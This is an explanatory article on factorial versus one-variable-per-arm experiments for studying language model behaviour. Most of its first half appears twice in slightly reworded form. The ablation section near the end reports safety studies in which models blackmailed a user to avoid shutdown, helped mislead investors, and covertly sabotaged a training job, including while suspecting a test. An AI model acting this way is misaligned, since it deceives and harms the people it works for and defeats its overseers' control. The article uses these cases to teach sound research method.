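# Factorial experiments on language model behaviour: one variable per arm, in parallel fresh sessions

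## What it takes to say why a model behaved as it did

A factorial experiment varies two or more conditions and records the outcome under their combinations. The method began in agricultural field trials and spread to engineering and psychology. Researchers now use it to find out which feature of an input caused a large language model's behaviour. For example, a user might want to know what in a request led an assistant to overlook an obvious mistake. Asking the assistant is not much help. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, cites a test by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar in which models did rather poorly at explaining their answers in terms of what a different input would have produced. The researcher therefore has to run the model on the different input and compare the results, and most of the difficulty lies in making that comparison fair.

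### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and hands the longer text back to the model for the next step. Beckers describes the whole machine as a family of conditional distributions P(y | x), one for each input x, over the possible outputs y. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the steps:

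P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

*Heads or Tails* (2025) adds that each token also depends on a random number drawn at that step, which the formula leaves out. So the same prompt sent twice will often get different answers.

How much a model's answers to the same prompt differ depends on the task. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, using ten wordings of the request and collecting 100 answers per model for each wording. Differences between repeats of the same prompt on the same model accounted for 10.6% of the variance in the originality of the ideas and 33.7% of the variance in their number. The wording explained only 4.2% of the variance in the number of ideas, so if a researcher had run each wording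 once, differences in the counts would have mostly reflected the choice of model and chance. The team picked a creative task because it allows varied answers, and a question with one correct answer should produce less variation between repeats.

Most interfaces have offered a temperature setting that controls how random the model's sampling is. Setting it to zero does not remove all variation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its documentation that results at temperature 0.0 are still not fully deterministic, and Haase and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to how graphics processors split and batch the work. Some newer models no longer let users adjust the temperature. According to an error message posted in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, the model accepts only the default value, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*,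 a reseller's page, lists temperature among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores. Researchers therefore have to treat a model's behaviour as a rate and estimate it from many runs.

The x in the formula is the *context*, meaning all the text the model receives when it produces its next output. In a conversation, that includes everything before the latest message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that its interface is stateless, so the server keeps nothing between requests and the developer's program sends the full history each time. The developer can also write the earlier assistant turns by hand. OpenAI's documentation likewise describes each request as independent, with earlier messages and outputs passed back in to make a conversation. Both companies also offer ways to store the history on their side, which reduces how much the developer has to send, but the model still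 receives the old text as input. OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens in a chain of responses as input again.

Suppose someone asks a question q₁, gets an answer y₁, and then asks q₂. The model produces its second answer from q₁, y₁ and q₂. Because y₁ was randomly sampled, two conversations with identical questions can give the model different inputs for its second answer.

A *session* is one run of a model, from an empty conversation to the end, with any number of exchanges. A *fresh session* contains nothing from any earlier session.

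### Effects, factors and arms

Suppose a user gives an assistant a spreadsheet with an error in it and asks for a summary. The user mentions that the summary is due in one hour and that the figures were already checked. The assistant writes the summary and does not mention the error. Either remark might have contributed to the omission, but perhaps neither did, because the assistant may sometimes miss the error whatever the user writes.

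The *causal effect* of a change to the input is the difference between the distribution of outcomes under one input and the distribution under the other, all else equal. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) recommends defining such effects on events in the space of possible outputs, because the interesting questions are about properties of the whole text, such as its topic, and hardly ever about single tokens. Here the event E is that the assistant points out the error, and the effect of changing the input from x₀ to x₁ is

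P(E | x₁) − P(E | x₀).

"All else equal" has a fairly exact meaning for a language model. According to *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026), the model, the prompt, the decoding configuration (such as temperature) and the data supplied with the prompt fix the distribution of a model's outcome. Two groups of sessions meant to differ only in a deadline must therefore share the model version, the settings, the supplied data and every other word of the request.

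An effect defined in this way explains a rate rather than a particular reply, and there is some dispute about whether anything could explain a particular reply. Beckers holds that the answer to "what if the prompt had been different?" is whatever the model produces when given the other prompt, however many times one runs it. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, against whom he argues, want the imagined run to reuse the random draws of the real one. That requires access to the sampling routine, which commercial providers do not give. The disagreement matters when explaining a single transcript but not when comparing rates, because over many draws both methods give the other prompt its ordinary distribution of replies.

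A *factor* is a variable that the experimenter sets, and its *levels* are the values it can take. Here the deadline is factor A and the remark about checked figures is factor B, and each is either present or absent. An *arm*, also called a "condition" or "cell", is a group of sessions that all receive the same combination of levels. The *control arm* has every factor at its reference level, which here means neither remark is present. It shows what the model does without them, and the researcher compares the other arms with it. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) bases its whole procedure on such a baseline. It runs the task repeatedly under fixed conditions to estimate a baseline distribution, then changes the prompt and observes how the distribution moves.

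Real studies have more factors and more levels per factor. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tests Google's Gemma 4 on documents that contradict each other. Its arms combine settings of three "dials": the wording of the headers (neutral or framed), the wording of the bodies (verbatim, mixed or loaded), and the number of times a cue phrase appears (0, 1 or 2). The disagreement between the documents stays the same in every arm, so a change in the model's choice has to come from the presentation.

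With two factors at two levels each there are four possible arms. The rates below are as invented as the rest of the example.

| Arm | A: deadline in one hour | B: "figures already checked" | Sessions in which the assistant points out the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | no | no | 80% |
| A alone | yes | no | 70% |
| B alone | no | yes | 60% |
| Both | yes | yes | 20% |

The deadline alone lowers the rate at which the assistant catches the error by 10 points, and the remark about checking lowers it by 20. These are differences between the true rates, which a researcher never sees directly. If a researcher ran one session in the control arm and one in the deadline arm, the assistant would behave the same way in both 62% of the time. In another 14% of such pairs, it would catch the error only under the deadline, the opposite of the deadline's true effect.

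The first three rows of the table form a *one-variable-per-arm design*, which statisticians call one factor at a time. It has a control arm, plus arms that each differ from it in exactly one factor. Adding the fourth row makes it a *factorial design*, whose arms combine the levels of two or more factors, and because no combination is missing it is a *full factorial*. Every arm in the full table still has neighbours that differ from it in one variable. Control and A alone differ only in the deadline, and so do B alone and both. Only the diagonal pairs (control against both, A alone against B alone) differ in two. It is therefore misleading to describe the choice of design, as people often do, as one between changing one thing at a time and changing several things at once. A factorial contains all the single-variable comparisons of the smaller design and repeats each of them against a different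 background. In the example, the deadline lowers the result by 10 points when the user has not mentioned any checking and by 40 when the user has, a dependence that statisticians call an *interaction*.

*AfriSyCo* (2026) reports an experiment with nearly this design. It tests whether models adopt a false answer presented in a follow-up message, using questions in African languages. One factor is how assertively the message presents the false answer ("Candidate answer" or "Correct answer"), and the other is whether the message also tells the model to verify the question independently. The study crosses the two factors on 1,415 observations and repeats this two-by-two design in three families of wording, which were fixed in advance. In a separate condition outside that design, the message attributes the false answer to an earlier reply and also asks for verification. *AfriSyCo* treats this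 condition as a composite and does not attribute the gap between it and a plain assertion to assertiveness alone.

### Fresh sessions and parallel running

Researchers usually recommend running the arms in separate new sessions, side by side. Using new sessions and running them in parallel are two precautions that guard against different problems.

Fresh sessions keep earlier text out of the context. A researcher could instead send all four versions of the spreadsheet request in one chat, starting with the control. The assistant's first reply would point out the error in 80% of cases. When the researcher then sent the same request with a deadline, that first reply would still be in the context, and the model could repeat what it said about the error without examining the spreadsheet. The researcher would learn little about the effect of the deadline. A *sequential design* gives several conditions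 one after another in the same conversation, and *carryover* is the influence of an earlier condition, or of the model's answer to it, on a later answer.

*Experimental Design 101*, a lecture page by the research group geniie-lab, likens keeping the conversation history to a within-subject design in psychology, in which each participant goes through all the conditions, and resetting it to a between-subject design, in which each participant goes through only one. The page adds that the likeness is loose, because repeated calls do not change a model's parameters. A psychologist who tests the same person twice has to accept carryover from the first condition, but a researcher can avoid it by testing a language model with the same parameters in a new, empty conversation.

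Running the arms in parallel keeps changes over time from being confused with the effect of the variable. A provider can alter a model or the software that serves it without changing its name, so if all the control sessions run on Monday and all the deadline sessions on Friday, a difference between them could come from the deadline or from such a change. Using fresh sessions doesn't prevent this, but they are still needed because carryover can occur even in parallel chats if each one works through several conditions. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) spread its arms evenly over time in a four-factor prompt experiment on a DeepSeek model. It sent every prompt in eight complete batches, which gave each cell eight independent responses. Any shift between one complete batch and the next therefore applies to all the cells.

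### A case of confounding

When two possible causes vary together, the data cannot show which of them produced the change, a problem called *confounding*. A researcher who ran only the control arm and the arm with both remarks would see the rate fall from 80% to 20%, but could not tell whether the remark about the deadline, the remark about checking, or the two together caused the fall.

Helzner (2026), in *2×2 Factorial Synthesis*, documents a case in which this happened by accident. His project measures how closely a model's choices follow subjective expected utility, a standard of rational choice that ranks options by the value of their possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the chooser thinks they are. The measure, α, is higher when choices concentrate more sharply on the top-ranked option. In the initial study, described in *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (Helzner, 2026),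 OpenAI's GPT-4o read small sets of insurance claims and picked one claim from each to forward for investigation. It saw each of 100 problems three times at each of five temperatures, with the claims in a different order each time. As the temperature rose, α fell.

Helzner's next study changed both the model, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the task, to a set of Ellsberg gambles, which are bets where some of the odds are unknown. The decline did not reappear. Because both had changed, the two studies could not show whether the model, the task or their combination was responsible. He then ran the two remaining combinations of model and task, collecting about 3,000 more choices. Each cell in the table gives the median slope of α against temperature, followed by the probability that the slope is negative.

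| | Insurance claims | Ellsberg gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −30.8; 0.99 (initial study) | −48.0; 0.98 (added afterwards) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.6; 0.56 (added afterwards) | −18.8; 0.77 (failed replication) |

GPT-4o shows the decline on both tasks and Claude does not clearly show it on either, so the change of model looks like the main reason for the failure. I would not rely too heavily on this conclusion.

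## What it takes to say why a model behaved as it did

A factorial experiment varies two or more conditions and records the outcome under their combinations. Agricultural researchers developed the method for field trials, and engineers and psychologists later adopted it. Researchers now use it on large language models to find out which feature of an input produced a behaviour. For example, when an assistant overlooks an obvious mistake, its user may want to know what in the request caused that. Asking the assistant doesn't help much. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) cites a test by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar in which models did rather poorly at explaining their answers in terms of what a different input would have produced. The remaining option is to run the model on the different input and see what it does, and most of the difficulty lies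 in making the comparison fair.

### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling routine draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and hands the longer text back to the model for the next step. Beckers describes the whole machine as a family of conditional distributions P(y | x), one for each input x, over the possible outputs y. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the steps:

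P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The formula leaves out a random number that *Heads or Tails* (2025) makes explicit. This number is new at each step, and the output token depends on it too, so the same prompt sent twice will often get two different answers.

How much repeated answers to the same prompt differ depends on the task. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request in ten ways and collected 100 answers for each pairing of model and wording. Differences between repeats of one prompt on one model accounted for 10.6% of the variance in how original the ideas were and 33.7% of the variance in how many there were. The wording of the prompt explained only 4.2% of the variance in the number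 of ideas, so a researcher who tried each wording once on one model and compared the counts would mostly have been measuring chance variation. The team picked a creative task because it allows varied answers, and a question with one correct answer should show less variation.

Many interfaces offer a setting called temperature that controls how much randomness enters the draw. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, warns in its documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at temperature 0.0, and Haase and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to how graphics processors split and batch the work. Some newer models don't let users change the temperature. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* posted an error message saying that the model accepts only the default value, and the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, from the vendor OpenRouter,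 lists temperature among the settings that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores. A researcher therefore has to treat a model's behaviour as a rate and estimate it from many runs.

The x in the formula is the *context*, meaning all the text the model receives when it produces its next output, including any earlier messages in the conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that its interface is stateless, so the developer's program sends the full history with each request. The developer can also write the earlier assistant turns by hand. OpenAI likewise documents each request as independent, and developers make a conversation by passing earlier messages and outputs back in. Both companies also offer ways to store the history on their side. The developer then doesn't have to resend the old text, but it is still part of the input, and OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens in a chain of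 responses as input again.

Suppose someone asks a question q₁, gets an answer y₁, and then asks q₂. The model produces its second answer from all three. Since y₁ was sampled at random, the model's input when it answers q₂ can differ between two conversations with identical questions.

A *session* is one run of a model from an empty conversation to its end, whether it holds one exchange or fifty. A *fresh session* contains nothing from any earlier run.

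### Effects, factors and arms

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a spreadsheet that contains an error. The user mentions that the summary is due in one hour and that someone has already checked the figures. The assistant writes the summary without mentioning the error. Either remark might have contributed to the omission, or neither, because the assistant may sometimes miss the error whatever the user writes.

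The *causal effect* of a change to the input is the difference between the distribution of outcomes under one input and the distribution under the other, all else equal. *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* (2025) defines such effects on events in the space of possible outputs, because the interesting questions are usually about properties of the whole text, such as its topic, and not about single tokens. Here the event E is that the assistant points out the error, and the effect of changing the input from x₀ to x₁ is

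P(E | x₁) − P(E | x₀).

"All else equal" has a fairly exact meaning for a language model. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) lists the things that determine the distribution of a model's outcome: the model, the prompt, the decoding configuration (such as temperature) and the data supplied with the prompt. Two groups of sessions that should differ only in a deadline must therefore have the same model version, settings and spreadsheet, and the rest of the request must be worded identically.

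An effect defined in this way explains a rate but not a particular reply, and researchers disagree about how to reason about a single reply. Beckers holds that to find out what would have happened with a different prompt, one can simply run that prompt, as many times as one likes. Chatzi and colleagues and Ravfogel and colleagues, whom Beckers argues against, tie the imagined run to the random draws of the real one. This requires access to the sampling routine, which users of the most popular commercial models do not have. The disagreement matters for explaining a single transcript but not for comparing rates, because over many draws both methods give the other prompt its ordinary distribution of replies.

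In experimental design, a variable that the experimenter sets is a *factor*, and the values it can take are its *levels*. Here the deadline is factor A and the remark about checked figures is factor B, and each is either present or absent. An *arm*, also called a "condition" or "cell", is a group of sessions that all receive the same combination of levels. In the *control arm*, every factor is at its reference level, which here is absent. This arm shows what the model does without either remark, and the researcher compares the other arms with it. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) builds its procedure on such a baseline. The researcher runs the task repeatedly under fixed conditions to estimate a baseline distribution, then changes the prompt and sees how the distribution moves.

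Real studies often have more factors and more levels per factor. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) tests Google's Gemma 4 on blocks of text that recommend different answers. Its arms combine settings of three "dials": the wording of the headers (neutral or framed), the wording of the bodies (verbatim, mixed or loaded), and the number of times a cue phrase appears (0, 1 or 2). The blocks disagree in the same way in every arm, so a change in the model's choice has to come from the presentation.

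With two factors at two levels each there are four possible arms. The rates below are as invented as the rest of the example.

| Arm | A: deadline in one hour | B: user says the figures were already checked | Sessions in which the assistant points out the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | no | no | 80% |
| A alone | yes | no | 70% |
| B alone | no | yes | 60% |
| Both | yes | yes | 20% |

The deadline alone lowers the rate by 10 points, and the remark about checking lowers it by 20. These are differences between the true rates, which a researcher never sees directly. If a researcher ran one session in the control arm and one with the deadline, the assistant would behave the same way in both 62% of the time. In another 14% of such pairs, it would catch the error only under the deadline, the opposite of the deadline's true effect.

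The first three rows of the table form a *one-variable-per-arm design*, which statisticians call one factor at a time. It has a control arm, plus arms that each differ from the control in exactly one factor. Adding the fourth row makes it a *factorial design*, one whose arms combine the levels of two or more factors, and because no combination is missing it is a *full factorial*. The full table still allows comparisons that change only one variable. Control and A alone differ only in the deadline, as do B alone and both. Only the diagonal pairs (control against both, A alone against B alone) differ in two variables. A full factorial thus contains all the single-variable comparisons of the smaller design and repeats each of them against a different background. In the example, the repeat shows that the deadline lowers the result by 10 points when the user has not mentioned any checking and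 by 40 when the user has. Statisticians call such a dependence an *interaction*.

*AfriSyCo* (2026) reports an experiment with nearly this design, on how models respond when a follow-up message gives a false answer to a question in an African language. One factor is how assertively the message presents the false answer ("Candidate answer" or "Correct answer"), and the other is whether it also tells the model to verify the question independently. The study crosses the two factors on 1,415 observations and repeats this two-by-two design in three families of wording fixed in advance. A separate condition attributes the false answer to an earlier reply and also asks for verification. The paper treats that condition as a composite and does not interpret a comparison with it as the effect of assertiveness alone.

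### Fresh sessions and parallel running

A careful experimenter runs the arms in separate new sessions, side by side. That is two precautions, and they guard against different things.

Fresh sessions keep earlier text out of the context. If the researcher tried all four versions of the spreadsheet request in one chat, starting with the control, the assistant's first reply would point out the error 80% of the time. In those cases, the description of the error would already be in the context when the researcher sent the same request with a deadline, and the assistant could repeat it without checking the spreadsheet again. The researcher would learn little about the effect of the deadline. Giving several conditions one after another in the same conversation is a *sequential design*, and the influence of an earlier condition, or of the model's answer to it, on a later answer is *carryover*.

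According to *Experimental Design 101*, a lecture page from the research group geniie-lab, keeping the conversation history resembles a within-subject design in psychology, in which each participant goes through all the conditions. Resetting it resembles a between-subject design, in which each participant goes through only one. The page adds that the comparison is loose, because repeated calls do not change a model's parameters. A psychologist who tests the same person twice has to accept some carryover, because the participant cannot be made to forget the first condition. A researcher testing a language model can avoid this by opening an empty conversation with the same parameters.

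Running the arms in parallel keeps the date from varying with the condition. A provider can alter a model, or the software that serves it, from one day to the next, so if all the control sessions run on Monday and all the deadline sessions on Friday, a difference between them could come from the day or the deadline. Fresh sessions don't prevent this, and parallel running doesn't prevent carryover if each chat works through several conditions. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) used complete batches to spread the arms evenly over time in a four-factor prompt experiment on a DeepSeek model. Every prompt was sent once in each of eight batches, which gave each cell eight independent responses, so any change between batches would apply to all the cells.

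### A case of confounding

When two possible causes vary together, the data cannot show which of them produced the change. This problem is called *confounding*. A researcher who ran only the control arm and the arm with both remarks would see the rate fall from 80% to 20%, but could not tell whether the deadline, the remark about checking, or the two together caused the drop.

Helzner (2026), in *2×2 Factorial Synthesis*, documents a case in which this happened by accident. The project measures how closely a model's choices follow subjective expected utility, a standard of rational choice that ranks options by the value of their outcomes, weighted by how likely the chooser thinks they are. The measure, α, is higher the more the choices concentrate on the top-ranked option. In the initial study, described in *What the GPT-4o Temperature Result Showed* (Helzner, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o read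 small sets of insurance claims and picked one from each to forward for investigation. At each of five temperatures, the model saw each of 100 problems three times, with the claims in a different order each time. On the whole, α fell as the temperature rose.

Another study changed both the model, to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the task, to a set of Ellsberg gambles, which are bets where some of the odds are unknown. The decline did not reappear. Because both had changed, the two studies could not show whether the reason was the model, the task or the combination. Helzner then ran the two missing combinations of model and task, which took about 3,000 further choices. Each cell of the table gives the median slope of α against temperature, followed by the probability that the slope is negative.

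| | Insurance claims | Ellsberg gambles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −30.8; 0.99 (initial study) | −48.0; 0.98 (added afterwards) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.6; 0.56 (added afterwards) | −18.8; 0.77 (failed replication) |

GPT-4o shows the decline on both tasks and Claude does not clearly show it on either, so the change of model looks like the main reason for the failure. But the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. The probability that GPT-4o's slope is steeper than Claude's is only about 0.8 on each task. GPT-4o also ran at temperatures up to 1.5, while Anthropic's interface stops at 1.0. Without the 1.5 runs, GPT-4o's probability of a decline on the gambles drops to 0.77, the same as Claude's, and the probability that its slope is steeper than Claude's drops to 0.61. The 90% interval for an interaction between model and task runs from −88 to 79, which excludes almost nothing.

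*Factorial Synthesis* (2026) is one researcher's exploratory report. Helzner acknowledges that it was not pre-registered and that the factorial framing came after the failed replication. Helzner also points out that "model" combines several variables. GPT-4o and Claude differ in training data, post-training and how their providers implement temperature, and the four cells cannot separate the effects of these differences.

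Other groups have also had to separate variables that were first changed together. *Knowing the Store* (2026) improved a memory system for AI agents by changing the memory index and two parts of the prompt at once, then ran a factorial to find out which change had mattered. The index raised the score by 0.198. The two prompt changes moved it by 0.013 and −0.019, with intervals that include zero. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) studies agents stuck with a tool that always fails. Two earlier experiments had compared an impersonal technical notice with a first-person message of reassurance, which differ in both content and grammatical person. The new experiment adds a first-person technical message and an impersonal reassuring one, so that all four combinations of content and person are covered.

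### Three views and four questions

Researchers can disagree about which sessions to run. One option is to change one variable per arm, which makes each arm easy to compare with the control and keeps the number of arms small. Another is to test every combination of variables, because the effect of one may depend on the others and only the combined arms can reveal this. A third is to test within a continuing conversation, because people use these systems in conversations and a fresh session leaves out the history that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

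Which of them is right for a given study turns on four questions:

- How much do earlier turns change later answers?
- How often does the effect of one variable depend on another?
- Does one edit to a prompt change only one thing? *Compared to What?* (2026) argues that it never quite does, since every variable has to enter the prompt in some particular wording.
- Are the sessions independent of each other, simultaneous, and representative of how people use the model?

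## The case for changing one variable per arm

If two groups of sessions differ only in a deadline, and the assistant catches the error less often in the group with the deadline, the researcher can conclude that the deadline lowered the rate once chance has been ruled out. John Russell, who hired the statistician R. A. Fisher at the Rothamsted agricultural station, made the same case for changing one thing at a time in 1926. He wrote that an experiment is a question put to nature and that "only one question should be asked at a time". *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems* (Frey, 2008) quotes the passage at the start of a history of the subject because Fisher went on to argue the opposite.

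The design also needs fewer arms than a full factorial. With k factors at two levels each, it needs k + 1 arms instead of 2ᵏ, so ten factors take 11 arms instead of 1,024. Where factors have more than two levels, it needs one control arm plus one arm for each non-control level of each factor. The Gemma 4 experiment, whose three factors have two, three and three levels, would need 6 arms instead of 18.

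An arm that goes wrong spoils only its own comparison, unless it is the control arm, which every comparison uses. This matters because experiments often go unfinished. In the lecture accompanying his slides, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lec 18* (2008), Frey recalls auditing a farm machinery maker that had planned some 30 experiments but could produce reports on about 5. Test equipment had broken down, or the engineers had found a good enough setting and moved on. Someone who changes one factor at a time can stop at any point and still use the comparisons already made. A study of a language model can also be cut short, for instance if the provider retires the model.

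Finally, changing one variable per arm measures the effect of that change in the system as it stands, which economists call a comparison with "business as usual". In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) reviewed 27 factorial experiments in leading economics journals and found that 19 had ignored interactions in the analysis, which gives wrong inferences unless the interactions are zero. They show that researchers who mainly want the effect of each treatment by itself can leave the combined cells empty, which keeps the inferences valid and increases statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. In the spreadsheet example, dividing 240 sessions into three arms of 80 instead of four arms of 60 shrinks the standard error of the comparison between control and deadline by about 13%. A factorial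 can more than recover that precision by averaging the deadline's effect over both settings of the other remark, but it then estimates that average rather than the deadline's effect in the system as it stands.

### The statistical defence

Most statisticians since Fisher have advised against changing one factor at a time, and its defenders have supported it only under certain conditions. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, writing in 1947, wanted to find the settings that maximize an outcome. As Frey quotes them, they complained that a factorial experiment uses observations on regions that may be of no interest, and they wanted each stage of the experiment to depend on the results so far. They called such a plan "sequential", referring to the order of the experimenter's decisions. "Adaptive" is a safer word here, because each trial could still be a fresh session.

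Cuthbert Daniel (1973), in *One-at-a-Time Plans*, defended changing one variable at a time as economical when random error is small compared with the expected effects. He warned that the estimates may be biased and that interactions between pairs of factors can usually explain the bias. As a rule of thumb, he held that a scientist who has learned much this way must have been studying effects at least three or four times as large as the average random error of a trial.

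Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer (2003) noted in *A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* that nobody had tested Daniel's rule, and set out to test it. Their adaptive plan starts from some combination of levels and changes one factor. The experimenter keeps the change if the outcome improves and otherwise reverses it, then changes the next factor from the best combination found so far, until every factor has been tried. They compared this plan with orthogonal arrays, which are fractional factorials (balanced selections from the full set of combinations), using the same number of runs for both.

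They took 66 outcomes from 27 published full factorials in engineering, all with at most six factors. Because these experiments had covered every combination, the team could simulate either plan on them with any amount of random error. One experiment measured the porosity of a ceramic coating sprayed under 16 combinations of four settings. Without random error, the array achieved about three quarters of the possible improvement every time and never found the best combination, while the adaptive plan averaged 90%. When the random error was as large as the effects of the factors, the adaptive plan's average fell to 52%, while the array's fell only slightly.

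The table gives averages over all 66 outcomes. Each cell shows the percentage of the possible improvement that the adaptive plan achieved, then the same figure for the orthogonal array. Noise is the ratio of random error to the effects of the factors. Interaction strength is the share of the factors' influence that main effects cannot account for.

| Interaction strength | Noise 0 | Noise 0.4 | Noise 1.0 |
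|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (under 0.1) | 100 / 99 | 94 / 94 | 69 / 75 |
| Moderate (0.1 to 0.25) | 96 / 90 | 86 / 86 | 64 / 70 |
| Strong (0.25 to 0.5) | 86 / 67 | 77 / 63 | 56 / 50 |
| Dominant (over 0.5) | 80 / 39 | 72 / 37 | 59 / 35 |

The adaptive plan has its biggest lead where interactions are strong, even though it cannot estimate them. It can still benefit from them because it keeps any change that helps. The small array does badly there because it confounds interactions with main effects. A full factorial would not have that problem, so these results do not show that changing one factor at a time beats testing every combination, or that it is the best way to adapt. *A Comparison of Maximum-Seeking Methods* tried four methods on two-factor problems and found that both adaptive methods beat both fixed ones, but steepest ascent, which can change several factors together, did better than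 one variable at a time.

### Whether language models meet the conditions

Frey and colleagues recommend one-at-a-time plans for deterministic computer simulations when runs are few, because these simulations have no noise. A language model is as convenient to run as many simulations, but its answers vary. In the spreadsheet example, a single session has a noise ratio of about 1.9, well outside the table's range. Averaging over 20 sessions per arm lowers this to about 0.43, and averaging over 100 lowers it to about 0.19. Averaging can also satisfy Daniel's rule. If each arm counts as one trial, the random error of its rate p over n sessions is √(p(1 − p)/n). The deadline arm needs 189 sessions for its 10-point effect to be three times that error, and 336 for it to be four times. For the 20-point effect of the remark about checking, the corresponding numbers are 54 and 96.

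If a task takes few enough resources to run, a researcher can reduce the noise by running more sessions. More sessions in the same arms won't reveal interactions, though, because they only measure the same single comparisons more precisely. In *Integration of Techniques in Process Development*, Box imagined a game in which an experimenter picks a method and a devil's advocate then picks the system it must explore. Against one factor at a time, Box would pick a system with large interactions. These are a weakness of the design, but other methods have weaknesses too, and Box could also pick systems that would trouble fractional factorials and steepest ascent.

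Of these conditions, the goal fits this subject least well. Friedman and Savage wanted to find a maximum, and Frey and colleagues acknowledge that their adaptive plan yields less information to explain the improvement. Suppose an operator starts from the request with both remarks, where the assistant catches the error 20% of the time, and wants to raise that rate. Dropping the deadline raises it to 60%, and then dropping the remark about checking raises it to 80%. In the opposite order, the rate goes from 20% to 70% to 80%. Both orders reach the best prompt after three arms, but removing the deadline adds 40 points in the first and only 10 in the second. An operator who only wants a better prompt can ignore this difference, but it matters to a researcher who wants to know why the assistant missed the error.

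A researcher using an adaptive plan also has to wait for one result before choosing the next arm, so the arms cannot all run in parallel, and the model may change between them. Running the current best arm again beside each new one guards against this, but roughly doubles the number of sessions. The plain design avoids the problem because all its arms are fixed in advance and can run together.

### Ablation

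Machine learning researchers call a one-variable-per-arm experiment an *ablation*. They remove one component, such as a search tool or a paragraph of instructions, from a working system, rerun the test and attribute the change in the result to the missing component. The complete system is the control arm.

Safety researchers use ablations to investigate why a model misbehaved. In a 2025 Anthropic study of agentic misalignment, models from several developers took harmful actions in simulated settings, including blackmailing a user to avoid being shut down. Its successor, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), examines whether the model in each new case made an ordinary mistake or understood that it was acting against its instructions. A model's written reasoning may not be faithful, so the team also looks at what alternatives the model had and how "nearby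 runs or ablations" changed the behaviour.

In one fictional scenario, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped the founder of a failed company send investors a misleading figure. In a neighbouring run, it recognised the problem and refused to send the notice. The second run is good evidence that GPT-5.5 could see what was wrong, but it does not show why the model behaved differently in the first, because neighbouring runs can differ in the sampled answers and the course of the conversation. An ablation would remove one chosen detail, such as the lawyer's instruction not to send the notice yet, and compare how often the model helps mislead investors with and without it over many sessions.

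The study does hold a scenario fixed while changing the model. Twelve models each ran 20 times as a research agent at an AI company, managing a training job that the agent had earlier objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly altered the work in 11 of its 20 runs, and the only other covert case was one run of Kimi K2.6. Lynch and colleagues say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank the models. By their interval method, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from 34% to 74%.

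In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that it suspected it was being tested. It covertly sabotaged the job in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8. The researchers did not control whether the suspicion arose, so these groups are not two arms of an experiment. Whatever prompted the suspicion might also have prompted the sabotage. To find out whether suspicion affects sabotage, the researchers would have to add or remove something that causes suspicion.

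The comparison between models is also limited because the team refined the scenario by trying it on some of them, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They caution that a low rate for another model may only mean that they never found the version of the scenario that would trigger the behaviour in it. The differences between models therefore apply only to that scenario, and the models might rank differently in another.

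### The choice of control arm

Every one-variable-per-arm design has this limit. It estimates the effect of a factor only at the control arm's settings of all the others, which Frey and colleagues call a *conditional main effect*. For the deadline, it is

P(E | deadline, B = b) − P(E | no deadline, B = b),

where E is that the assistant points out the error and b is the control arm's setting of the remark about checking. Its two values are the 10-point loss without the remark and the 40-point loss with it. Neither figure is an error. They answer different questions, and the three-arm design contains only the first.

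In a farming example from the lecture notes *Multi-Factor Experiments*, extra fertiliser raises the yield of a basic variety of corn from 10 to 12 and that of an improved variety from 14 to 18. A farmer who tested fertiliser only on the basic variety would measure a gain of 2 and could not know that the improved variety gains 4.

In the spreadsheet example, adding each remark on its own to the bare request produces losses of 10 and 20 points, 30 in all. Ablation instead starts from the request with both remarks and removes each on its own, which produces gains of 40 and 50 points, 90 in all. The true difference between the two requests is 60 points. Both experiments change one variable per arm and measure their effects correctly, but neither set of effects adds up to that difference.

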